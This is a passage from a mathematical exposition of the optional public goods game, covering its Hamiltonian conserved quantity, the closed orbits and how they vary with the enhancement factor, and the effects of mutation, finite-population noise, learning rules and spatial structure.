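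l(f)f′ + g(z)z′ = −l(f)g(z) + g(z)l(f) = 0

So H keeps its initial value. Equations of this form are called a Hamiltonian system, and H is their Hamiltonian. For a frictionless pendulum, H is the total energy, which stays constant as the pendulum's height and speed change.

H is like the height of a landscape above the square. The population moves along a contour line, where the height is constant, so it returns to its starting point if that line is a closed loop.

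### The shape of the landscape

To find L, split l(f) into two fractions, σ/f − (r − 1 − σ)/(1 − f). This gives, with natural logarithms,

L(f) = σ log f + (r − 1 − σ) log(1 − f)

The formula for G is longer, but only its behaviour near the edges matters. Near z = 0, F(z) is close to 1 − r/N, so g(z) is close to (1 − r/N)/z. Near z = 1, F(z) is close to −(r − 2)(N − 1)(1 − z)/2, while the denominator of g(z) is close to (N − 1)(1 − z)². Their ratio is −(r/2 − 1)/(1 − z). Each of these fractions contributes a logarithm:

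G(z) = (r/2 − 1) log(1 − z) + (1 − r/N) log z + R(z)

The remainder R(z) stays bounded. Fellner, Latos and Suzuki (2018), in *Large-time asymptotics of a public goods game model with diffusion*, prove this by writing its slope as a ratio of two polynomials, the lower of which, 1 + z + … + z^(N−2), is never zero between z = 0 and z = 1. For N = 5 and r = 3, the remainder is

R(z) = −0.3 log(1 + z) − 0.3 log(1 + z²) + 0.6 arctan z

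which always lies between 0 and 0.1.

A logarithm falls to minus infinity as its argument approaches zero, so H also falls to minus infinity at an edge of the square if the corresponding logarithm has a positive coefficient. Each of the four coefficients is positive because of one of the assumptions about the game.

| Edge of the square | Term of H | Condition for a positive coefficient |
|---|---|---|
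| f = 0, no cooperators | σ log f | σ > 0: staying out is better than joining defectors |
| f = 1, no defectors | (r − 1 − σ) log(1 − f) | σ < r − 1: joining cooperators is better than staying out |
| z = 0, no loners | (1 − r/N) log z | r < N: contributing in a full group makes a loss |
| z = 1, only loners | (r/2 − 1) log(1 − z) | r > 2: contributing in a pair makes a profit |

Inside the square, H = L + G has a single peak, at Q. L rises until f reaches σ/(r − 1) and then falls, because l(f) changes sign there. G rises until z reaches ẑ and then falls, because g(z) has the same sign as F(z). H falls without limit towards all four edges.

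### Why the contour lines close

For any height h below the peak, the contour line at a given f passes through the values of z where G(z) = h − L(f). Since G rises from minus infinity to its maximum at ẑ and then falls back to minus infinity, there are two such values, one on each side of ẑ, if h − L(f) is below that maximum. If h − L(f) equals the maximum, the only value is ẑ, and if it is greater, there is none.

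L also has a single peak, so the values of f with two solutions form one interval around σ/(r − 1). Over this interval, the lower solutions form one curve and the upper solutions another, and the two curves meet at both ends. They form a single closed loop that surrounds Q and stays away from the edges of the square.

The loop doesn't pass through Q, the only rest point inside the square, so the population's speed along it always exceeds some positive minimum. The population completes the loop in a finite time and then repeats it. In terms of x, y and z, the loop is a closed orbit in the triangle. Q is therefore a center, and every orbit around it is closed.

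The proof requires only that L and G each rise and then fall, so the landscape need not be a smooth dome. Fellner and colleagues give H the opposite sign, so they have a valley where Hauert and colleagues have a peak. They find that the valley's surface curves downwards in places when r is close to 2 and N is large, but curves upwards everywhere if r is greater than both 2 and N/3. They need it to curve upwards everywhere for a result about populations spread out in space, but the orbits of the replicator equation close without this property.

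H also determines how far a population swings. For example, with N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, a population that starts with 90 percent loners and the other 10 percent split evenly between cooperators and defectors has an H of about −2.51, compared with −1.92 at Q. Cooperators then become more common among the willing, and loners become rarer. When loners fall to 46.1 percent, f must be 83 percent for H to keep its original value, so the population is about 45 percent cooperators, 9 percent defectors and 46 percent loners. Loners reach their minimum of 6.2 percent when the willing are evenly split again. When loners rise back to 46.1 percent, f is 17 percent, so cooperators and defectors have exchanged shares. The population then returns to its starting point.

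Other models share this structure. *Cancer treatment scheduling and dynamic heterogeneity in social dilemmas of tumour acidity* (2016) adapts the proof to tumour cells that can produce two kinds of shared benefit. It follows the same steps: dividing by a positive function, finding a Hamiltonian that is the sum of one function of each variable, and showing that the Hamiltonian is infinite at the edges. Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, find closed orbits in a model where drug companies decide whether to follow the rules and regulators decide whether to inspect them. They note that imaginary eigenvalues are not enough to show that the orbits close, so they use a conserved quantity.

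### Bursts of cooperation when r is 2 or less

When r is 2 or less, f can only fall, so no orbit can close. Eventually f drops below σ/(r − 1), staying out pays better than taking part, and every orbit ends in the all-loner state.

If we follow an orbit backwards in time, f rises. At early enough times f was above σ/(r − 1), so z was falling, and the further back we go, the closer z was to 1. The orbit therefore also comes out of the all-loner state, which makes it homoclinic. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes the whole interior of the triangle as filled with such orbits.

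In the Hamiltonian, the difference comes down to one coefficient. For r below 2, r/2 − 1 is negative, so G rises to plus infinity as z approaches 1. H can keep its value there if L falls to minus infinity at the same time, which happens as f approaches 0 or 1. So the contour lines no longer close. Each one starts at the top right corner of the square, dips down, and ends at the top left corner. In the triangle these two corners are the same point, since the entire top edge stands for a population of loners. (When r is exactly 2, the term vanishes, and the contour lines meet the top edge between its corners.)

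With N = 5, r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, σ/(r − 1) is 62.5 percent. Suppose chance makes 1 percent of an all-loner population willing to play, and 95 percent of these players cooperate. The players earn more than loners and attract imitators until the share of loners has fallen from 99 to about 82 percent. By then only 62.5 percent of the players cooperate, and people begin to leave the game. When loners are back at 99 percent, about 18 percent of the remaining players cooperate. If fewer than 62.5 percent of the original players had cooperated, they would have earned less than loners from the start, and participation would not have grown.

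In a finite population, chance determines whether a burst of cooperation starts. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* points out that a single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with, so it is as likely to disappear as to be imitated. Cooperation becomes advantageous only once there is a second cooperator.

### Why wide orbits are slow

When r is between 2 and N, all orbits close, but they take different amounts of time. In the example with r = 3, small oscillations take 18.4 time units, while the orbit on which loners vary between 6.2 and 90 percent takes about 32, calculated numerically. In Polyak and Zdyrski's model, small cycles take about 80 time units and a larger one about 105. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find that in matching pennies, a two-player game with two actions each, the period under the ordinary replicator equation grows without limit as orbits approach the boundary.

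The population should slow down somewhat near any corner of the triangle, because a strategy that has become very rare needs time to recover. Near the all-cooperate corner, with r = 3, N = 5 and σ = 1, a rare defector earns 0.4 more than the cooperators, so the share of defectors grows at 40 percent per unit of time and doubles every 1.7 units. Near the all-defect corner, loners earn 1 more than the defectors and spread even faster. These growth rates are eigenvalues at the two corners and do not depend on how rare the growing strategy is, so a strategy that starts ten times rarer needs only a fixed amount of extra time to recover.

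At the all-loner corner, both eigenvalues are zero because the few willing players almost never find a partner. Any advantage comes from the few games played, and the chance of a game is proportional to the number of willing players. Suppose all willing players are cooperators and make up a small share u of the population. Each has about a 4u chance of finding a partner among the other four people in the sample, and gains 1 if they find one. The share u therefore grows at the rate 4u × u, or 4u². It takes about 12.5 time units to grow from 1 to 2 percent, and about 125 to grow from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

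The Hamiltonian shows how long an orbit spends near this corner. Let u again be the share of willing players, now of both kinds. Close to the corner, H is log f + log(1 − f) + ½ log u plus a constant, so the product u × [f(1 − f)]² stays the same along the orbit. The willing are therefore rarest when they are evenly split. Call their share at that moment u₀. Then u equals u₀/(16[f(1 − f)]²). Near the corner F(z) is about −2u, so f rises at the rate 2f(1 − f)u. Dividing a small step in f by this rate gives the time it takes, which is 8f(1 − f)/u₀ times the step. Adding up the steps from f = 0 to f = 1 gives a total of

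4/(3u₀)

If willing players fall to 1 percent of the population, passing the corner takes about 130 time units, seven times as long as a small oscillation. At 0.1 percent, it takes about 1,300. For very wide orbits, the time spent near the other two corners becomes negligible in comparison.

Hauert and colleagues noticed in numerical calculations that as orbits get closer to the edges of the triangle, the average composition of the population over a full cycle approaches 100 percent loners. They explain this heuristically by the slow motion near the all-loner corner.

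Both eigenvalues at the all-loner corner are zero, so linearisation cannot rule out that some orbits slow down near the corner and never leave it. The Hamiltonian H rules this out for r between 2 and N. H keeps its finite starting value along each orbit, but a population that ended at the corner would have to reach the top edge of the square, where H is minus infinity.

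## What happens to cooperation as the enhancement factor rises?

The closed orbits occur only in a middle range of enhancement factors. The table covers the whole range for a population with all three strategies present, assuming 1 + σ is less than N.

| Enhancement factor r | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 1 + σ | Everyone ends up staying out |
| From 1 + σ to 2 (only if σ is below 1) | Everyone ends up staying out, apart from brief bursts of cooperation after disturbances |
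| Above both 2 and 1 + σ, but below N | All three strategies oscillate forever on closed orbits |
| Exactly N | Loners disappear, and a mixture of cooperators and defectors remains |
| Above N | Everyone ends up cooperating |

In this subject, a "high" enhancement factor is above 2 and below N. Hauert calls factors of N or more "very high", and the oscillations end at those values.

### Too low for anyone to join

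If r is below 1 + σ, a player in a group made up entirely of cooperators earns r − 1, which is less than a loner's σ. In the equation for the share of loners,

z′ = [σ − (r − 1)f] z(1 − z)(1 − z^(N−1))

the square bracket is then positive for every f, so loners increase from any starting point. A few cooperators who appear among loners earn less than the loners even when they meet each other, so disturbances don't set off bursts.

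Bursts of cooperation occur only when the enhancement factor r is above 1 + σ and no higher than 2. With σ = 0.5, that means r above 1.5 and up to 2. When σ is 1 or more, the range is empty, and closed orbits begin as soon as r exceeds 1 + σ.

Cooperation cannot oscillate in groups of two, because the range 2 < r < N is empty when N = 2. The defectors' advantage is then F(z) = (1 − z)(1 − r/2), which has the same sign whatever the share of loners, z.

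### What happens at N and above

F(z) is the sum of the terms p(S) × (1 − r/S) for group sizes S from 2 to N. If r is above N, it exceeds every group size, so every term is negative. Contributing then raises a player's own payoff in every group, and cooperators do better than defectors whenever the share of loners is below 1. The share of cooperators among the willing, f, therefore keeps rising.

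Loners may still increase at first. With N = 5, r = 6 and σ = 1, they do so as long as fewer than a fifth of the willing cooperate, since σ/(r − 1) = 0.2. They could prevent full cooperation only by approaching 100 percent of the population, where F(z) is close to zero and f hardly changes. The constant of motion H rules this out. As z approached 1, the term (r/2 − 1) log(1 − z) in H would fall to minus infinity, and no other term could offset it while f stays between its starting value and 0.2. So f passes 0.2 and continues towards 1, and the loners, who now earn less than the willing, disappear.

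If r equals N, contributing breaks even in a full group. Without loners, every mixture of cooperators and defectors is then a rest point, and these mixtures form one edge of the triangle. Loners can invade them only if the fraction of cooperators is below σ/(N − 1). While loners are present, some groups are smaller than N, so f rises.

Hauert and colleagues illustrate this case with N = 3, r = 3 and σ = 1, where loners can invade if fewer than half of the players cooperate. H then equals log f + log(1 − f) plus a function of z, so an orbit that leaves the edge at f returns at 1 − f. If a few loners enter a population of 20 percent cooperators and 80 percent defectors, they increase to about 42 percent and then die out, leaving 80 percent cooperators and 20 percent defectors. If loners appear when cooperators are already in the majority, they start to decline immediately, but f rises slightly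 before they disappear. Chance can move the population along the edge in either direction, but each appearance of loners moves it towards cooperation.

### The same regimes in simulations

Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024), in *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups in the Optional Public Goods Game*, looked for these regimes in simulated populations with σ = 1. With 10,000 players in groups of five, everyone became a loner at r = 1 and a cooperator at r = 6. At r = 3.5, the shares of the three strategies oscillated widely. At r = 2.5, they fluctuated only slightly around fixed values, although the replicator equation predicts closed orbits there too.

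The copying rule may explain the difference. In these simulations a player almost always copies someone who is clearly better off, whereas under the replicator equation the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff difference.

In a second set of runs, with 8,192 players and more random copying, Stock and colleagues varied the group size N. Loners took over up to r = 2, and cooperators took over from r = N upward. In groups of two, the outcome switched directly from loners to cooperators. In larger groups, runs with r between 2 and about 2.5 most often ended in full cooperation, which the replicator equation does not predict. The simulations cannot distinguish the threshold 2 from 1 + σ, because the two are equal when σ is 1.

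### Averages over one cycle

In the oscillating range, one can ask how much cooperation there is on average. Dividing the equation for z′ by z(1 − z^(N−1)), and using x = f(1 − z), gives

z′/[z(1 − z^(N−1))] = σ(1 − z) − (r − 1)x

The left side is the rate of change of some function of z alone. After a full orbit z is back at its starting value, and so is that function, so its rate of change averages zero. The right side must average zero too. Writing x̄, ȳ and z̄ for the average shares over an orbit, and using 1 − z̄ = x̄ + ȳ, we get

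x̄/(x̄ + ȳ) = σ/(r − 1)

This is the value of f at the rest point Q. Dividing by 1 − z as well shows that f itself averages σ/(r − 1). Both results hold on every orbit.

The average payoffs follow even more directly. For any strategy i, the replicator equation can be written as

xᵢ′/xᵢ = Pᵢ − P̄

The rate of change of log xᵢ equals strategy i's payoff minus P̄, the population's mean payoff. Since log xᵢ returns to its starting value after a full orbit, this difference averages zero over the orbit, so each strategy's payoff has the same average as P̄. Loners always earn σ, so cooperators and defectors also average σ.

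For loners, the replicator equation is P̄ − σ = −z′/z, so the population earns more than σ on average while loners are declining and less while they are increasing. With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, there is an orbit on which loners vary between 90 and 6.2 percent of the population. As loners decline on this orbit, the average player gains a total of log(0.9/0.062), or about 2.7, compared with staying out, then loses the same amount as loners return.

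Hauert and colleagues conclude that in the long run no one does better or worse than the loners. That is true of a player who keeps one strategy for a whole cycle, but cooperators are more numerous when payoffs are high and defectors when they are low. Calculated numerically, the average payoff on this orbit, weighted by the number of players using the strategy at each moment, is about 1.13 for cooperators and 0.87 for defectors. The average across both groups is still 1.

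The public good therefore adds nothing to the population's average payoff. Without it, everyone would be a loner and still earn σ. The option to stay out does help, because in the compulsory game with the same r everyone ends up defecting and earns nothing. The title *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism* refers to this lack of progress by alluding to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

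### Do the shares themselves average their values at Q?

In the preprint of the Red Queen paper, Hauert and colleagues write that the time averages of the frequencies correspond to the equilibrium values. But in their full analysis, *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, they write that the averages depend on the starting state and that only the ratio of cooperators to defectors is fixed.

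The full analysis is right. On the orbit just described, loners average about 57 percent, compared with 46 percent at Q, so fewer people take part on average. Cooperators and defectors average about 21 percent each, compared with 27 percent each at Q.

The average of z differs from ẑ, the value at which F is zero, because F is curved. Dividing the equation for f′ by f(1 − f) shows that F(z) averages zero over an orbit. If F were a straight line, z would therefore average ẑ. But on this orbit F falls only to about −0.2, near z = 0.78, and then climbs back towards zero as z approaches 1. Periods when almost everyone is a loner therefore add a lot to the average of z but very little to the average of F. In rock-scissors-paper, where payoffs depend linearly on the shares, the averages equal the values at the rest point.

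### Why a more valuable good attracts more free riders

Hauert and colleagues find that, in the oscillating range, the share of cooperators among players willing to join the game averages σ/(r − 1). This share falls as r rises, even though contributions produce more.

This happens because players can choose whether to take part. At Q, taking part must be worth exactly σ, because if it were worth more, loners would join. When σ is 1, two thirds of participants must cooperate for the game to be worth that much at r = 2.5, but only two sevenths at r = 4.5. A more productive pool can support more free riders before people start to leave, so defectors increase until taking part is worth only σ.

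The cooperators' share of the whole population behaves differently because participation also changes. The table gives the composition at Q for N = 5 and σ = 1.

| r | Cooperators among the willing (f) | Cooperators (x) | Defectors (y) | Loners (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 67% | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| 3 | 50% | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 3.5 | 40% | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| 4 | 33% | 27% | 53% | 20% |
| 4.5 | 29% | 26% | 64% | 10% |

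As r rises from 2.5 to 4.5, the share of the population willing to take part grows from 34 to 90 percent, and almost all of the increase consists of defectors. Cooperators peak at about 27.3 percent of the population near r = 3.3 and then decline slightly, a pattern Hauert notes on his page about well-mixed populations. Whether a higher r "favours defection", as Hauert and colleagues put it, therefore depends on the measure. The cooperators' share of participants, f, falls throughout this range, but their share of the whole population, x, rises at first.

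The table lists values at the rest point. It does not give the average of x over a cycle, because that also depends on the size of the orbit.

As r approaches 5 from below, the rest point approaches 25 percent cooperators and 75 percent defectors. When r is just above 5, everyone ends up cooperating. In general, the cooperator share x at Q approaches σ/(N − 1) as r approaches N from below, and the long-run outcome jumps to full cooperation once r exceeds N. Raising r between 2 and N therefore does not gradually bring the population closer to full cooperation.

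### Group size and the loner's payoff

The group size N does not affect f at Q, since σ/(r − 1) does not contain it. But if more people are invited to each game, a larger share must decline for the groups to stay small enough. With r = 3 and σ = 1, loners make up 29 percent of the population at Q when N = 4, 46 percent when N = 5 and 76 percent when N = 10. Cooperators and defectors each fall from 36 to 27 to 12 percent. The average number of willing people in a sample changes much less, from 2.8 to 2.7 to 2.4.

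If r rises in proportion to N, so that a contributor's own return in a full group stays the same, larger groups also have a lower f. With σ = 1, raising N from 5 to 10 and r from 3 to 6 reduces f from 50 to 20 percent.

Hauert and colleagues point out that raising the loner's payoff σ leaves the share of loners at Q and increases the share of cooperators. Q is the share of loners at which cooperators and defectors earn the same, and it doesn't depend on σ. But when loners earn more, a larger fraction of those willing to play must cooperate for the game to be as attractive as staying out. With N = 5 and r = 3, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.5 leaves loners at 46 percent of the population, while cooperators increase from 13 to 40 percent and defectors fall from 40 to 13 percent.

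A higher loner's payoff σ also raises everyone's average payoff, which equals σ. Hauert and colleagues therefore suggest promoting cooperation by raising σ or reducing the group size N instead of raising the enhancement factor r. This advice applies only while r is below N.

### When players have fixed neighbours

The thresholds at 2 and N also depend on random mixing. In *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, Szabó and Hauert place players on a square grid, where each interacts with its four nearest neighbours and copies only them. With σ = 1, loners take over below r = 2, as before. All three strategies coexist from r = 2 to about r = 4.6, where loners die out. Without the option to stay out, cooperators survive only above about r = 4.53.

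The shares on the grid change with r much as they do at Q. Over the range of r where all three strategies coexist, the share of cooperators varies little, while the shares of defectors and loners vary much more.

On a grid, full cooperation can begin at values of r well below N, because cooperators form clusters and so mostly meet each other. With eight neighbours per player and groups of five, Hauert finds that loners disappear above r = 3.01 and defectors above 3.68. Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, simulated games between pairs with σ = 0.8. Cooperators took over a honeycomb grid once r exceeded 1.8, which is below the group size of 2, whereas a randomly mixed population playing in pairs would end up with only loners.

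The equal-payoff result does not hold on a square grid either. When r is only a little above 1 + σ, Hauert and Szabó find that the average payoff falls below σ, so the population would be better off without the public good.

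## In what sense are the oscillations stable?

Sigmund describes Q as "a stable point surrounded by closed orbits". He means that nearby populations stay close to Q, not that they return to it. Hauert and colleagues call Q neutrally stable in their original analysis.

### What a shock does

With N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, a population at rest at Q has 26.9 percent cooperators, 26.9 percent defectors and 46.1 percent loners. If a shock turns a tenth of the population from cooperators into defectors, the cooperators' share of the willing, f, falls from 50 to 31 percent. The constant of motion H drops from −1.92 to −2.07 and keeps its new value, so the population cannot return to Q. The value of f then swings between 31 and 69 percent, and the share of loners between about 22 and 72 percent.

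The effect of a second shock depends on its timing. If the same shock comes a full cycle later, when f is again 31 percent, loners swing between about 4 and 94 percent. If it comes half a cycle later, when f is 69 percent, it returns the population exactly to Q.

The size of the oscillations therefore depends on the population's whole history of shocks. Shocks also change the period, because wider orbits take longer to complete, so a population that has had a shock gradually drifts out of phase with one that has not.

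The coexistence of the three strategies is more robust. Every mixture of the three except Q lies on a closed orbit, so a shock can end the oscillations only by eliminating a strategy or by moving the population exactly to Q.

### A degenerate model

Hauert and colleagues call the dynamics "highly degenerate". They list five properties that a typical model would not have: a center, a constant of motion, a heteroclinic cycle, a rest point with zero eigenvalues, and an even number of Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by being the only one to switch strategy. Typical games have an odd number of these, but this one has two, Q and the all-loner state, where a lone volunteer earns σ like everyone else.

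Hauert also calls the center "structurally unstable", which means that an arbitrarily small change in the equations can alter the pattern of orbits. The real parts of the eigenvalues at Q are exactly zero, and almost any change to the equations makes them slightly positive or negative. Changing r, σ or N within the oscillating range does not have this effect, because the equations keep their form and still have a constant of motion.

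A small change in the rules does. Suppose that a volunteer who finds no partner earns σ − δ instead of σ, where δ is the cost of a wasted search. Cooperators and defectors bear this cost equally often, so F(z) and the equation for f stay the same. The equation for loners becomes

z′ = z(1 − z) × {[σ − (r − 1)f](1 − z^(N−1)) + δz^(N−1)}

The new term pushes the population towards staying out, and pushes hardest when loners are already common. Upward swings of z therefore gain more than downward swings lose, and the oscillations widen. Near the rest point they grow at the rate

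δ(N − 1)z^(N−1)(1 − z)/[2(1 − z^(N−1))]

For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, this is about 0.051δ. If δ is 0.1, a tenth of the loner's payoff, each swing near the rest point is about 10 percent wider than the one before. Almost every population ends up with only loners. If lone volunteers earn slightly more than σ instead, δ is negative and the population spirals in to the rest point.

No closed orbits remain when δ is positive or negative. After division by the positive factor used to find H, the flow expands the area of every patch of states if δ is positive and shrinks it if δ is negative. This rules out a closed orbit, because the flow would carry the region inside it onto itself and leave its area unchanged.

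### Mutation

People sometimes try a strategy at random instead of copying someone. The biological equivalent is mutation, and Sigmund suggests the term "exploration rate" for people. The effect of this random exploration on cycles is best understood in rock-paper-scissors.

Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, studied a version in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses ε. Each player also switches to each of the other two strategies at a rate μ. This adds the term μ(1 − 3xᵢ) to the replicator equation for strategy i, which raises shares below a third and lowers shares above it. Near the state with equal thirds, deviations grow at the rate

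(ε − 1)/6 − 3μ

If losses equal gains (ε = 1), the game without mutation has a center, as the optional game does. The growth rate is then −3μ, so any mutation damps the oscillations.

If losses exceed gains, the population without mutation spirals outwards and spends longer and longer near each corner. Mutation opposes this, and the oscillations die out if the mutation rate μ is above (ε − 1)/18. Below this value, the outward push is stronger near the middle of the triangle, but mutation keeps the population away from the edges, so the population settles into a stable limit cycle between the middle and the edges. The rest point changes stability at the critical rate through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a small limit cycle appears around it.

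For ε = 1.225, the critical mutation rate is 0.0125. In Mobilia's calculations, the oscillations die out at a mutation rate of 0.02. At 0.01, each share keeps oscillating around one third with a period of about 10, and at 0.001 each share swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

Mobilia assumed that every strategy mutates into every other at the same rate. In *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, Toupo and Strogatz (2015) tried other patterns, such as rock mutating into paper with no other mutations. They found stable limit cycles in every pattern they considered, even when the mutation rate and the excess of losses over gains were both arbitrarily small. For patterns that leave the rest point at equal thirds, the critical mutation rate is (ε − 1)/3 divided by the number of mutation pathways. With all six pathways, this gives Mobilia's (ε − 1)/18.

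They did not prove that limit cycles exist for all mutation patterns. They also assumed that adults mutate, and noted that the equations differ if offspring mutate instead.

This is not a proof for the optional public goods game, whose payoffs are not linear in the shares. But one can add Mobilia's mutation term to its equations and repeat the calculation for small oscillations. This adds μ(1 − 2f)/(1 − z) to the rate of change of f, which pulls f towards one half, and μ(1 − 3z) to the rate of change of z, which pulls z towards one third. For N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, small oscillations then shrink at a rate of about 3.4μ. With μ = 0.01, each swing is little more than half as wide as the one before.

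A small uniform mutation rate μ makes the oscillations near the rest point shrink for every r between 2 and N, whatever the loner's payoff. Mutation therefore turns the center into an asymptotically stable rest point, as it does in rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses. This calculation does not cover wide orbits or uneven mutation, and it does not produce a limit cycle. Some other public goods games have limit cycles even without mutation.

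### Chance in finite populations

*Stochastic differential equations for evolutionary dynamics with demographic noise and mutations* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2012) adds a noise term to the replicator equation to represent the chance effects of a finite population. The noise is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the population size.

For a large class of copying rules, including one in which players with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, the noise does not depend on the game. The method therefore also applies to games with many players and nonlinear payoffs. If each player has one chance to copy per unit of time, chance typically changes a share x in that time by about

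√(x(1 − x)/M)

For a strategy with 27 percent of the population, this is 4.4 percentage points when M is 100 and 0.44 when M is 10,000.

Such changes accumulate around a center because the population does not return to a fixed orbit after each one. A random change from Q can only move the population outwards, and a change from any other state moves it to a slightly wider or narrower orbit. As in a random walk on a plane, the population tends to get further from its starting point, and it eventually reaches an edge of the triangle.

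Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied this process in a population of three species, each of which replaces one of the others. Two random individuals meet, and if one's species dominates the other's, it may replace the other with a copy of itself. The equations for an infinite population have a center and a constant of motion, but individual encounters in a finite population do not preserve that constant.

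In a simulated population of 200, the path wandered outwards from the rest point until it reached the boundary. Given enough time, two of the three species die out. The researchers estimated the probability of extinction over time and compared their formulas with simulations of 100 to 1,000 individuals.

They wanted to explain an experiment with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that dominate one another in a cycle. In a well-mixed flask, only one strain survived.

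How long coexistence lasts depends on the type of stability. According to *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010), the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the population size if the infinite population has a stable attractor with all species present. The time grows only with the logarithm of the population size if coexistence is unstable, and as a power of the population size if the orbits are neutrally stable.

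The size of the noise suggests that that power is about 1. Random changes add up in proportion to the square root of time, so after a time t the population has typically moved a distance proportional to √(t/M). The time needed to cross the triangle is therefore roughly proportional to M, and a population ten times as large keeps all three strategies about ten times as long.

Hauert reports that in the optional game, finite populations under the replicator rule spiral outwards until only one strategy is left. The survivor depends on which strategy disappears first. If defectors disappear first, cooperators displace the loners. This may explain why some simulations by Stock and colleagues ended in full cooperation at values of r only slightly above 2.

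Wide orbits are especially risky because they pass close to the all-loner corner. If only 1 percent of a population of 1,000 is willing to take part, those ten people play so few games that selection does little to counteract chance.

### When strategies can return

Random switching can bring a lost strategy back. Sigmund considers switches so rare that one strategy takes over the whole population before the next switch. In his model, two randomly chosen players compare payoffs, and the one who earned less copies the other. If they earned the same, a coin toss decides who copies whom.

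In a population of cooperators, half of the random switches produce a defector, who takes over. The other half produce a loner, who earns less than the cooperators and disappears. In a population of defectors, half of the switches produce a loner, who takes over. In a population of loners, half of the switches produce a cooperator, who is as likely to go back to being a loner as to gain an imitator and set off a takeover. A quarter of switches therefore end the all-loner state, compared with half for the all-cooperator and all-defector states.

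In the long run, the population spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half staying out. These fractions do not depend on r in a large population, as long as r lies between 1 + σ and N. In particular, r need not exceed 2, because the population moves along the edges of the triangle, where cooperators never have to compete with defectors and loners at once. Such a population still goes through all three strategies in order, although the closed orbits have disappeared. (Punishers change these fractions a great deal.)

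With more frequent switching, the three strategies can coexist. Traulsen and colleagues note that all types are almost always present if the mutation rate is not too small compared with 1/M. In his rock-paper-scissors model, Mobilia finds that chance then sustains large, irregular oscillations, which he calls quasi-cycles. Small random pushes can similarly keep a swing moving despite friction. The optional game may well have quasi-cycles too, since uniform mutation also damps its small oscillations.

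### Other ways of learning

Besides the replicator rule, Hauert and colleagues tried one called "imitate the better", in which players always copy someone who did better, however small the difference. They simulated 5,000 players over a million interactions with N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, and found stable oscillations.

The oscillations survived random changes of strategy and occasional copying of players who did worse. They also persisted when r, σ and N varied at random.

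According to the paper's caption, the simulations "confirm the stability of the cycles in finite populations", but this applies only to the new rule. Under the replicator rule, finite populations drift outwards until they lose strategies.

In the theory for infinite populations, the stability of Q under "imitate the better" depends on the parameters. Hauert and colleagues report in *The Dynamics of Public Goods* that Q can attract nearby states, repel them or be a center. With r = 3 and σ = 1, it is a center.

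These values are special because σ is half of r − 1, so half of the willing cooperate at Q. Replacing f by 1 − f then gives the same equations with time reversed, so the second half of each orbit mirrors the first and the orbit closes. Other values of σ lack this symmetry. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the orbits close for every σ between 0 and r − 1.

So the infinite population has closed orbits of every size at the same parameters where the simulation gave stable oscillations. Hauert says that in finite populations Q tends to become unstable under this rule, but "a weakly attracting periodic orbit" often emerges. The evidence for this orbit comes from simulations, not a proof.

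Under a third rule, best-reply dynamics, players occasionally switch to whichever strategy would earn the most at that moment. Hauert and colleagues find that the population then usually spirals in to Q along a series of straight lines.

On one such path, with N = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, 80 percent of the willing players cooperate when defecting becomes the best reply. At the same point one cycle later, about 66 percent cooperate, and after another cycle 61 percent do. Under the replicator equation, the share would be 80 percent every time.

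The table compares the three rules for r between 2 and N, as Hauert describes them.

| Learning rule | Infinite population | Finite population |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in proportion to the payoff difference (replicator equation) | Closed orbits around Q | Orbits widen until one strategy is left |
| Always copy someone who did better | Q attracts, repels or is a center | Often a weakly attracting periodic orbit |
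| Switch to the best reply | Most paths spiral in to Q | Some noise, otherwise the same |

The rules lead to different results because a successful strategy spreads at a different speed under each. Under the replicator equation, the speed depends on the size of the strategy's advantage and on how many people already use it. A strategy that has just become the best is often rare, so it spreads slowly at first. By the time it is common, a different strategy may be better, but many people are still copying the old one. This delay makes the population overshoot Q.

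Under "imitate the better", how fast a strategy spreads depends on how many players use it, but not on the size of its payoff advantage. The population therefore no longer spends a long time near the all-loner corner. If every loner who meets a cooperator copies them, cooperators grow from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the population in about 0.7 time units, compared with about 125 under the replicator equation with r = 3.

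Under best-reply dynamics, how fast people switch to the best strategy doesn't depend on the size of its advantage or on how many already use it. They can adopt it even when it is rare, so it starts spreading immediately and the population overshoots less.

The one exception is when defectors are very common at the start, because the best reply is then to stay out. Cooperators and defectors leave in proportion to their numbers, so f does not change. In the example, if f is below a third, staying out remains best until only loners are left. The spiral towards Q then starts only if a random disturbance brings in some cooperators.

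Hauert and colleagues call their results "extremely robust". This is fair for their main claim, that the option to stay out keeps defectors from taking over permanently. But whether the orbits are closed, and even whether regular oscillations persist, depends on how people learn.

### Fixed neighbours on a grid

Hauert and colleagues also placed players on a square grid, where each has eight neighbours. Each player and its eight neighbours are invited to a game centred on that player's site, so everyone can join nine games per round. Players may then copy a neighbour who earned more in total, with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

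With σ = 1, cooperators survive without loners only if r is above about 3.90, but with loners they survive at every r above σ + 1 = 2. Above about 4.17, loners die out and cooperators survive without them. These thresholds depend on neighbourhood size and the copying rule, so they differ from those that Szabó and Hauert found with four neighbours.

A simple case shows how clusters of cooperators can survive without loners. Suppose that cooperators fill one half of the grid and defectors the other, with a straight border between them, and that each player copies the most successful player in their neighbourhood.

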